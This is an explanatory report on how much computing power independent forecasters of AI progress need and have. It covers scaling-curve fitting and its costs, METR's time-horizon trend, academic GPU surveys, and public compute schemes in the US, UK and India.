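# Compute access and independent forecasting of AI progress

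## What goes into a forecast of AI progress, and where is computing power needed?

A forecast of AI progress is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or when they will reach some milestone. Most forecasts rest on measurements of how well models predict text, how they score on tests, and how fast the scores have been rising. Taking these measurements requires compute, the computing power used to train, run or test AI models, and compute costs money. The largest compute budgets belong to "rich institutions", meaning AI companies and a few universities and nonprofits that spend far more on compute for research than is normal in academia. How much a researcher elsewhere can forecast alone depends a good deal on the kind of forecast.

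Forecasters work in roughly four ways. They train small models and extrapolate to large ones, fit curves to results that others have published, test each new model and extend the trend, or ask people (or AI forecasting systems) for probabilities. They mix these methods, and one person's probability is often based on another's trend line.

### Four ways to make a forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss is its average error in doing so. Loss falls smoothly enough as developers add compute that a formula fitted to small training runs, called a scaling curve, can predict the loss of larger ones. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers tested this on particle-physics models, whose loss measures their error on physics data. They fitted a curve to training runs that each used at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP (arithmetic operations) of compute. They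 then trained five more models, the largest with 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. The curve's predictions differed from the measured losses by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

That accuracy is impressive, but extrapolation gets harder with distance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the curve's slope widens the error band as the target moves away from the pilot runs, and warns that a change in the training data or method can change the curve itself. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), small runs also have errors from limited tuning and from the random seed that starts each run, and extrapolation carries these errors to the larger scale. Even an accurate loss prediction is of little use to a minister who wants to know whether next year's models can break into a power company's network.

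This method needs compute to train models, which makes it the hardest of the four to do on a small budget. But others can do some of the training, since anyone can fit a curve to published results. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, tests its formulas partly on five published sets of language-model training runs.

A forecaster can go further in that direction and train no models at all, working instead from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted curves to about 100 public models. In the scores of 77 of these, a single dimension, something like general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family of models that share a training recipe and differ in size, this general ability rose linearly with the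 logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues call such a curve an observational scaling law. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well the stronger GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. GPT-4 already existed, so this was a test on held-back data rather than a forecast of the future, but it is still the right sort of test to run.

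Here, compute is needed only to run models whose scores nobody has published. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce many of their main results.

Scores on many benchmarks can also be combined into a single capability index. Forecasters often cite the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. An index is convenient because individual benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. But the essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives a reason for caution about reading an index's slope as the speed of progress. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better, since a small increase in score could mean a large gain in real ability or hardly any. If that is right, questions such as "is progress accelerating?" need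 a scale whose units mean more than those of most benchmarks.

The time horizon is an attempt at such a scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the measure and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. METR then connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its steps, and has the resulting agent attempt every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to that decline, and the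 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which is easy to mistake for how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

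Forecasters plot horizons against the models' release dates and extend the line. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If that pace held for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

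*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous outsider (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that shift would move the forecast date of a milestone by only a little over four months. An error in the doubling time, by contrast, compounds, and an error of 10% would put next year's projected 270 hours anywhere from about 220 to 350.

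As models improve, the existing tasks also become too short to measure them reliably. The journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in April 2026, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Somebody has to keep writing longer tasks and paying experts to attempt them, an expense unrelated to computing power. The method uses compute to run the models, and agents need a lot of it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public comparison, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs.

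Collecting probability estimates takes very little compute. A survey needs willing respondents, and an AI forecasting system needs a model that someone else has already trained and some paid computing time to run it. In November 2026, for instance, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of an AI able to fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 was under 50%, but not by much.

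Stating that number took no resources, but producing the evidence behind the wider round of revisions that November did. Many forecasters were reacting to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded from test scores that the pace of development there was very roughly twice that of previous years. Mowshowitz thought nobody should have needed the report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing themselves. Either way, the forecasters' probabilities relied on measurements from inside the companies.

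### From operations to dollars

Training runs come in FLOP, and budgets come in dollars. The H100-hour, one hour on one Nvidia H100 chip, connects the two.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second (989 trillion, for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training). Real training runs fall well short of this because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of peak, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of a very large model, therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours, or about a month on 100,000 chips. At $2.50 an hour, the chip time costs about $176 million.

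Researchers, including Ruan and colleagues, estimate training FLOP with a rule of thumb: multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on), and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 84 H100-hours. This costs about $210, which a graduate student could easily afford.

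The price of $2.50 comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which used it in April 2026 to compare the costs of benchmarks. By late 2026 it was slightly low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A researcher who rents a few chips on demand should probably expect a price nearer the advertised rate. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relays data showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. Rents fell over a longer period, though, with the index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* dropping from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

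| Training run (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $2.50 | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 70 | $176 | $192 | $248 |
| 10^22 | 7,000 | $17,600 | $19,200 | $24,800 |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.76 million | $1.92 million | $2.48 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $176 million | $192 million | $248 million |

The choice of price changes a cost by at most two fifths, while each row of the table costs a hundred times the one above it. The assumed chip speed matters about as much as the price. If chips run at 30% of peak instead of 40%, every cost rises by a third. These figures cover only the chip time for one successful run. They exclude salaries, data, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments before a large run.

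By the same conversion, the $40,000 spent on testing for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would have rented 16,000 H100-hours, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Three meanings of "independent"

In the basic sense, a forecast is independent if the models' developers neither employ nor pay the forecasters. But those forecasters may still need a developer's permission or data.

METR's funding comes mainly from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and it takes no money from the major AI companies. It does accept free computing credits from them in exchange for helping to test their models. Because METR's work consists largely of running expensive models, these credits are almost as useful to it as cash, so it is not completely independent of the companies financially.

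Whether METR needs permission depends on what it is studying. Anyone with an account can test a public model, but the company decides who can see its unreleased models and internal records, and it can attach terms. For the assessment at Anthropic, the terms allowed the company to redact any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason may be good, but outsiders still have to take much of the argument on trust. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

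Other forecasters don't need permission to do their work, but they still depend on other people's data. ErnestScribbler could rework the time-horizon trend because METR publishes its results, but could not test for one possible bias, that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. The test requires data METR has not released, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for it.

Even the companies' critics can depend just as heavily on them for data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. His argument relies on figures that OpenAI and Google chose to release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on METR's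 tasks is much longer, at up to 27 hours, though the tasks and the ways of judging success differ. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company had not released equally detailed figures.

The companies' data can also point towards faster progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration on the capability index became hard to deny once METR's report added Anthropic's unreleased models to the chart, and outsiders cannot test those models however much they spend.

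## How much computing power do researchers outside rich institutions have?

Researchers outside rich institutions can in principle train small models and test public ones, but most academic AI researchers seem to have a handful of chips for a few days at a time.

The usual evidence on academics' computing power is a Brown University survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which asked academics in April 2024 what hardware they could use for their own projects. Most AI models are trained and run on GPUs (graphics processing units). Only 10% of respondents had access to any H100 GPUs. Most relied on older or cheaper ones, from the RTX 3090, a desktop card that cost about $1,300, to the A100, a data-centre chip that cost about $19,000. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while some could keep four for weeks or get 8 to 16 for days. Most respondents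 (85%) had no budget for renting computers in the cloud.

The sample included only 50 people at 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60% of them were PhD students. The researchers found them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so the sample was not random. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way on the 85% figure. People frustrated with their hardware may have been more willing to answer questions about it, but people in the online circles of a Brown research group may be better equipped than most.

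Two and a half years later, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026), an article on access to funding and equipment, describes academic AI with the same two figures, four GPUs and 85%. It cites a 2024 survey with identical results, so this is not a second measurement.

Published papers provide a better check. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the GPUs mentioned in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median set-up had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100s. This slightly overstates what academics have, because the papers include some by industry teams, which tend to have more hardware, and about half of the 2025 papers didn't report both the type and the number of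 their GPUs. Still, the result is close to the survey's.

Four A100s running for five days provide 480 GPU-hours. By peak speed, an A100 does slightly less than a third of the work of an H100, so this equals about 150 H100-hours, or $376 at the $2.50 rate. In Khandelwal and colleagues' timings of one model, the H100 was only a little over twice as fast, which would raise the total to about 210 H100-hours. Five days on four RTX 3090s are worth about $85. A typical academic experiment therefore uses between tens and a few hundred dollars' worth of chip time.

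Four A100s running continuously would supply about 11,000 H100-hours in a year, but few people have four to themselves. One respondent reported waiting two or three days for GPUs, and another said the waits were much longer before conference deadlines. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of the models researchers there can train.

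Universities can save money by owning hardware instead of renting it. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve the equivalent from Amazon for five years. But a university can't use its own GPUs to run a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its files private and charges outsiders for each use, so a group can have enough hardware to train small models and still have no money to test the newest ones.

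### Differences between and within countries

One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents was a professor at an American liberal arts college with no computing cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. A respondent in Oman said that GPUs were hard to find anywhere in the Middle East. Meanwhile, Switzerland was about to give its universities shared use of 10,000 H100s. These anecdotes cover a wider range of access than the phrase "four GPUs" suggests.

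Some universities in India are in the lower part of that range, although the country has a large university system and a national AI programme. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported in November 2026 that universities there were exploring sharing GPUs because they couldn't get enough affordable computing power on their own. The Manipal Institute of Technology in Bengaluru had eight GPUs, shared by its students and researchers. Cochin University of Science and Technology had 24 A100s, which it opened to other institutions for a fee. If all 24 ran without a break for a year, they would do about 9 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of the computation in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

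Buying more computing power is expensive. One H100 costs 2.55 to 5 million rupees in India, according to Mint. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, one of the country's elite engineering schools, plans a computing facility costing 2 billion rupees. That sum would buy between 400 and 780 H100s, with nothing left for buildings, cooling or staff. Universities in Africa and Latin America may be better or worse off, so the Indian figures should not be generalized to them.

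Access is also uneven within rich countries. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities (those officially classed as the most research-intensive) made up about 71% of the users of US national research computers and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Some of this concentration is expected, since R1 universities employ many of the country's researchers. The figures also cover every field of science, so they don't show how access is distributed among AI researchers.

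Money for computing research has also become more concentrated. In the most recent year of a survey of US computing departments that award PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it barely changed at the 10th and 25th. Allen and Taufer also report that median spending on computing research at R1 universities was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to build research capacity, and $14.9 million in other states. Departments buy their GPUs out of budgets like these, although research spending doesn't directly measure access to GPUs.

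Free national machines have done less for small universities than one might hope. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on a workshop where AI researchers and computing specialists discussed why poorer universities don't use them more. Many AI researchers didn't know what was available, and others were uncomfortable competing for it. Small institutions usually lacked anyone who could coach them through an application. Learning to use a national system also takes time, and participants thought many researchers judged it not worth the effort. These explanations are based on expert opinion rather than measurement.

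The workshop report describes another way to get computing power. Some academics work part-time at AI companies or send their students there as interns, which gives them access to clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. They can't always publish what they find, and a professor paid by a company is not an independent forecaster of that company's models.

### Who can use the public schemes?

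Several governments now offer researchers free computing time for AI. The value of these schemes to an independent forecaster depends on who can apply, how long approval takes, and whether the schemes pay for the use of closed models as well as for chips.

In the United States, the main scheme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. The foundation is now making NAIRR permanent. It awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the operations centre (Bruch 2026). If all $7 million a year went on renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would buy 2.8 million GPU-hours a year, or 4% of what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs. The scheme's capacity will therefore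 depend mostly on what government machines and private partners contribute, as it did in the pilot.

Unaffiliated researchers cannot apply to the NAIRR Pilot. Its rules, as presented in September 2025, require everyone on a project to work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). Companies may qualify, and US citizenship is generally not required, but applicants must use an institutional email address. ACCESS, an older national programme that allocates time on research computers in all fields, also rejects Gmail and Yahoo addresses, but it lets postdoctoral researchers lead projects. Both programmes may change, since the operations centre is still working out how the permanent NAIRR will run and the current ACCESS award ends in 2027.

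NAIRR is fairly quick for those who do qualify. Proposals are less than three pages long, and reviewers consider them about once a month. Start-up projects, which last up to three months, take about two weeks to review, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a university help page. A month's wait is tolerable for someone fitting a scaling curve but more of a nuisance for someone who wants to test a model the week it comes out.

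The same help page lists credits for using OpenAI and Anthropic models among NAIRR's offerings. This makes the scheme much more useful to forecasters than one that supplies only chips. But the pilot has relied on over 25 private-sector partners, by the NSF's count, so a forecaster who tests a company's model may well be using credits that the company donated. Gil and Jha also point out that paying to use a model does not give a researcher the model itself, which rules out some kinds of study.

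Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has received a more thorough assessment. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation published in November 2026. It covers the scheme's first two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, on which researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. The vast majority of users who answered a survey said the benefits were worth the time it took to get access, but the survey left out researchers who applied unsuccessfully or never applied. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, though the evaluators warn that demand is starting to strain it.

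Newcomers apply through AIRR's Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a page that UKRI, the national research funder, updated in October 2026. That is enough to run four or five GPUs day and night for the whole period, much more than four GPUs for a few days. Successful applicants can expect access about a month after they apply. When there isn't enough computing time for all the good proposals, UKRI decides partly by lottery and gives priority to people who haven't used the resource before. That seems a sensible way to stop experienced applicants from taking all the computing time.

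People working alone are again excluded, because the project lead needs a contract with an eligible organisation that lasts longer than the project, and must apply from a work email address that identifies them by name. PhD students without an employment contract may struggle to meet the contract requirement. ErnestScribbler, the outsider who reworked METR's time-horizon data, could not apply under that pseudonym.

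A forecaster could get round the affiliation rule by starting a small company, but the free computing could then make up at most 70% of the eligible costs of a feasibility study or industrial research project. To receive computing worth $25,000, the company would have to cover almost $11,000 of other costs. The scheme also provides no money, so a British forecaster can use an award to train models or to run models whose files are public, but not to pay for tests of closed models.

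Larger awards come with narrower conditions. Under rules from December 2025, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours through an Innovator route. Academic projects needed a lead at lecturer level or equivalent, which excluded PhD students and most postdocs. The total budget of 2 million GPU-hours was enough for 13 to 40 projects. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a route with up to 1.4 million GPU-hours for work in priority areas such as nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. The list also includes "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". A forecaster of AI progress could perhaps argue that their work belongs in that category, though it isn't an obvious fit.

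The table shows these amounts on one scale, with GPUs converted by peak speed, each Isambard-AI chip counted as one H100, and chips assumed to run at 40% of peak.

| Source of compute | GPU-hours | H100-hours | Training run it allows (FLOP) | Value at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four RTX 3090s for five days | 480 | 34 | 5 × 10^19 | $85 |
| Four A100s for five days | 480 | 150 | 2 × 10^20 | $376 |
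| Four A100s for three weeks | 2,016 | 632 | 9 × 10^20 | $1,580 |
| UK Gateway award | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | $25,000 |
| Cochin's 24 A100s for a year | 210,240 | 65,900 | 9 × 10^22 | $165,000 |
| Largest UK award | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 2 × 10^24 | $3.5 million |

A single Gateway award provides enough compute for more than 60 typical academic experiments on A100s, so public schemes can substantially relieve a shortage of chips for people whose employers make them eligible. However, even the largest UK award would cover only a fiftieth of a 10^26 FLOP run.

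The IndiaAI Mission, India's national programme, has wider eligibility rules. Mint reports that researchers, academic institutions, students and start-ups can rent GPUs from its shared facility at subsidised rates. But Ram Kumar Kakani, the vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, told Mint that academia's share of the computing and the subsidies had been very small. This is one university leader's account and includes no figures, but other universities also told Mint that they need more predictable access. Kakani suggests attaching a fixed number of GPU-hours to every project that the national research foundation funds. Indian universities are turning to technology companies for access to closed models, which some companies offer free or at academic rates.

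### Evidence that compute matters less than people suppose

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives some reason to doubt that academics are so short of computing power. The survey drew on a pool of about 31,000 email addresses of US-based researchers and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses in 2022. Respondents answered questions about the most compute-intensive project they had worked on in the previous five years. Academics had spent significantly less on computing than people in industry, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours.

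Respondents didn't see compute as their main problem. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy computing power. They had abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute.

This survey is larger and more careful than the one from Brown, and it deserves some weight. But GPU-hours are a poor unit for comparing the two groups. At peak speed, an A100 does more in one hour than an RTX 3090 does in four, yet an hour on either chip counts as one GPU-hour. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may be using slower chips. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at the hardware in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a major AI conference. Teams with industry authors reported set-ups about five times as powerful as those of academic teams. The two studies cover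 roughly the same years, and their findings are compatible if academics ran slower chips for longer.

The finding that lack of compute seldom stops a project is also weaker than it looks, because researchers choose projects that suit their equipment and may never plan the large experiments they would otherwise have to cancel. One of Gelles and colleagues' respondents described doing this, and Gil and Jha's workshop found it to be common. Lack of compute had led 76% of respondents to revise a project at least sometimes, and the heaviest users were the most worried about running short.

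The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer academics worked with very large models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the academic share of the most compute-intensive notable models had already fallen from around 65% in the early 2010s to around 10% in the early 2020s. Allen and Taufer report that by 2024 industry was producing nearly 90% of notable models, and Epoch AI could identify none from academia.

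The survey's result about data is probably its most useful one for forecasting. It fits the case of ErnestScribbler, who lacked METR's unreleased data, not GPUs. Compute still matters to forecasters in general, though. Most academics can pick a question that needs less compute when they can't afford the one they wanted, but someone who wants to know what this month's best model can do has to test that model or rely on somebody who has.

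The study of conference papers by Chen and colleagues raises a different doubt, about whether more hardware leads to better research. They ranked papers by the peak speed of the GPUs they reported. Between 2020 and 2023, the top fifth of papers in each year had 84% to 90% of the total GPU capability but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as year, venue and topic, they found that papers with ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. This is a small advantage, and most highly cited papers came from outside the top fifth.

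This suggests that a group with modest hardware can do work that others find useful. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws are an example from forecasting. But citations measure influence, and an influential forecast can be wrong. A direct test would compare how accurately groups with different budgets answer the same forecasting questions.

Chen and colleagues also measure only the GPUs that papers report, not how long the chips ran or what they cost. Their method cannot capture spending on closed models. A team could spend heavily on testing agents, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard did, and have no GPUs of its own to report.

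## How much computing power does it take to fit a scaling curve?

A typical academic experiment, with four A100 chips running for five days, uses about twice the compute needed to train a minimal set of models for a scaling curve. Tuning the models, repeating the runs and checking the curve against a larger model raise the cost from $180 to about $13,000. The resulting curve predicts loss. Predicting what a model can do from its loss is a separate problem, and more training runs don't necessarily help with it.

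### The formula and how to fit it

Most researchers start from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. People usually call their study Chinchilla, after the model it produced.

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.3, for example, halving the model-size penalty takes ten times as many parameters. The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss.

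The rule of thumb for training compute is 6ND FLOP. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out that the rule may fail for models that read very long texts, because it leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text.

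To use the formula, a forecaster picks a range of model sizes and amounts of data, then finds good training settings for each. Two settings matter a great deal: the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, and the batch size, the amount of text the model processes per step. After training the models, the forecaster uses a computer to search for the values of E, A, B, a and b that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Putting a larger N and D into the fitted formula gives the forecast. Before trusting the result, the forecaster should train at least one model well above the fitted range and compare its loss with the prediction.

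Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues followed this procedure for a publicly funded European project in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026). They trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. For each combination of size and data, they tried at least 15 pairs of learning rate and batch size. They left the largest model out of the fit so they could test the fit against it. They also released all the runs, which other researchers have already used.

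### A worked budget

Suppose a forecaster trains five models on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio people usually associate with Chinchilla. A model with N parameters then trains on 20N tokens, which takes 120N^2 FLOP, so doubling the number of parameters quadruples the compute.

| Training runs | Tokens per run | Total FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 1 billion | 3.0 × 10^17 | 0.2 | $0.50 |
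| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.8 | $2 |
| 200 million | 4 billion | 4.8 × 10^18 | 3.4 | $8 |
| 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9 × 10^19 | 13 | $34 |
| 800 million | 16 billion | 7.7 × 10^19 | 54 | $135 |
| All five, once | | 1.0 × 10^20 | 72 | $180 |
| All five, with 5 learning rates and 3 seeds | | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1,080 | $2,700 |
| One check at 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 4,130 | $10,300 |

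The largest of the five models accounts for three quarters of the $180. Training every size at five learning rates, with three random seeds for each rate, takes 75 runs instead of five. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model as a check still costs nearly four times as much as all 75 combined. On four A100s, the 75 runs would take about five weeks and the 7-billion-parameter run about four and a half months. One UK Gateway award would cover both, with almost half of its hours left over.

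All five models in this design have the same ratio of data to size, so a forecaster can't separate the model-size penalty from the data penalty using their final losses. Those losses can be used to fit only a simpler curve, in which reducible loss falls as 1/C^c, where C is training compute and c is a single exponent. Fitting the full formula requires varying N and D separately, as Ajroldi and colleagues did, or using losses recorded partway through training.

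Five learning rates may also be too few. *Small-Scale Experiments* trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. Trying 4 or 16 settings per size didn't produce a usable curve. With 64, the curve was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Five random tries would therefore have about a one in three chance of getting that close at the smaller size and a four in five chance at the larger.

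The models that need the most tuning are the cheapest to train. By the 6ND rule, 256 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would cost about $70 in total, a third as much as one billion-parameter run. The actual cost would be higher because tiny models leave much of a chip idle. But each 4-million-parameter run took less than an hour on one GPU, so 256 of them would cost at most $640 at the H100 rate.

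By the same reasoning, the forecaster in the worked example could tune the four smaller models fully, then train the 800-million-parameter model only three times, at the learning rate extrapolated from the smaller models. That would cut the cost from $2,700 to about $1,100.

### The price of extrapolating

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 1.3 million times larger than the biggest of the five pilot runs. If the fitted curve is exactly right at 800 million parameters but its exponent c is off by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss at 10^26 FLOP is off by a factor of 1.3 million to the power 0.01, which is 1.15, or an error of about 15%.

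A 15% error in reducible loss matters more for forecasting when loss will reach some level than for forecasting the loss itself. The curve that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted for the best use of compute has an exponent of 0.084 and puts the reducible loss at 10^26 FLOP at about 0.4. An error of 15% is then 0.06, or roughly 4% of the total loss. But loss falls so slowly that a developer would need about five times as much compute to lower it by 0.06. The forecast date could therefore be off by however long developers take to make their training runs five times larger.

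An error of 0.01 in the exponent is also optimistic. When Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula, the standard errors were 0.05 for a and 0.08 for b. Because c is about half as large as a and b, its error would be about half as large, which is still several times 0.01. These errors partly cancel within the range of the data, because the fit adjusts A, B and E to compensate for a wrong exponent. This compensation becomes less reliable the further the curve extends beyond the data.

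Adding the 7-billion-parameter run to the fit would narrow the gap between the fitted runs and the largest models to a factor of 17,000 and reduce the error from 15% to about 10%. This $10,000 run is a valuable test of the curve, but it does surprisingly little to close the gap.

The choice of formula can matter more than the exponents. The Chinchilla formula adds its two penalties together as if model size and data had separate effects. In *Skaling*, a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that model size and data interact, with extra data helping larger models more. Their formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which also has to be estimated. They fitted both formulas to the same training runs and used them to predict the results of three larger runs of about 10^22 FLOP. The average error was 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula and 0.7% with theirs.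 The advantage mostly disappeared on two other datasets, one of them Chinchilla's own, so the new formula may not always be worth the extra parameter.

Ajroldi and colleagues also compared the two formulas. The typical errors on the 1.7-billion-parameter test models were small, at 0.017 and 0.006, but the Chinchilla fit put E, the floor on the loss, at 1.42, and the newer formula put it at 1.03. The Chinchilla fit therefore implies that no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.42, while the newer formula predicts that a run of a little over 10^26 FLOP would. Small models can't show which value is right because their losses are far above the floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, independent fits that agreed closely near the data gave widely different values of E, even though each used 128 runs at every size.

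### Noise between training runs

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested the fitting procedure on models that other people had trained. They collected losses for 485 models from more than 40 families, set aside the largest models in each family, and fitted over 1,000 curves to different subsets of the rest. They then compared the curves' predictions with the actual losses of the largest models.

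Their best error was typically about 4%. Repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%, so it is unreasonable to expect much better from such a mixed collection. Studies that report errors below 1%, like Meta's, control the data and settings of every run. A 4% error is still useful, because assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%.

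Choshen and colleagues made much more accurate predictions when they used losses from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as well as the final losses. Measuring these extra losses takes almost no additional computing power, but including the earliest ones can make predictions worse. For some models, including the open families OPT and Pythia, leaving out losses from the first 10 billion tokens cut errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. A forecaster with a small budget can't use the same cutoff, since four of the five models in the worked example are trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens. Leaving out the first tenth of each run would be more practical.

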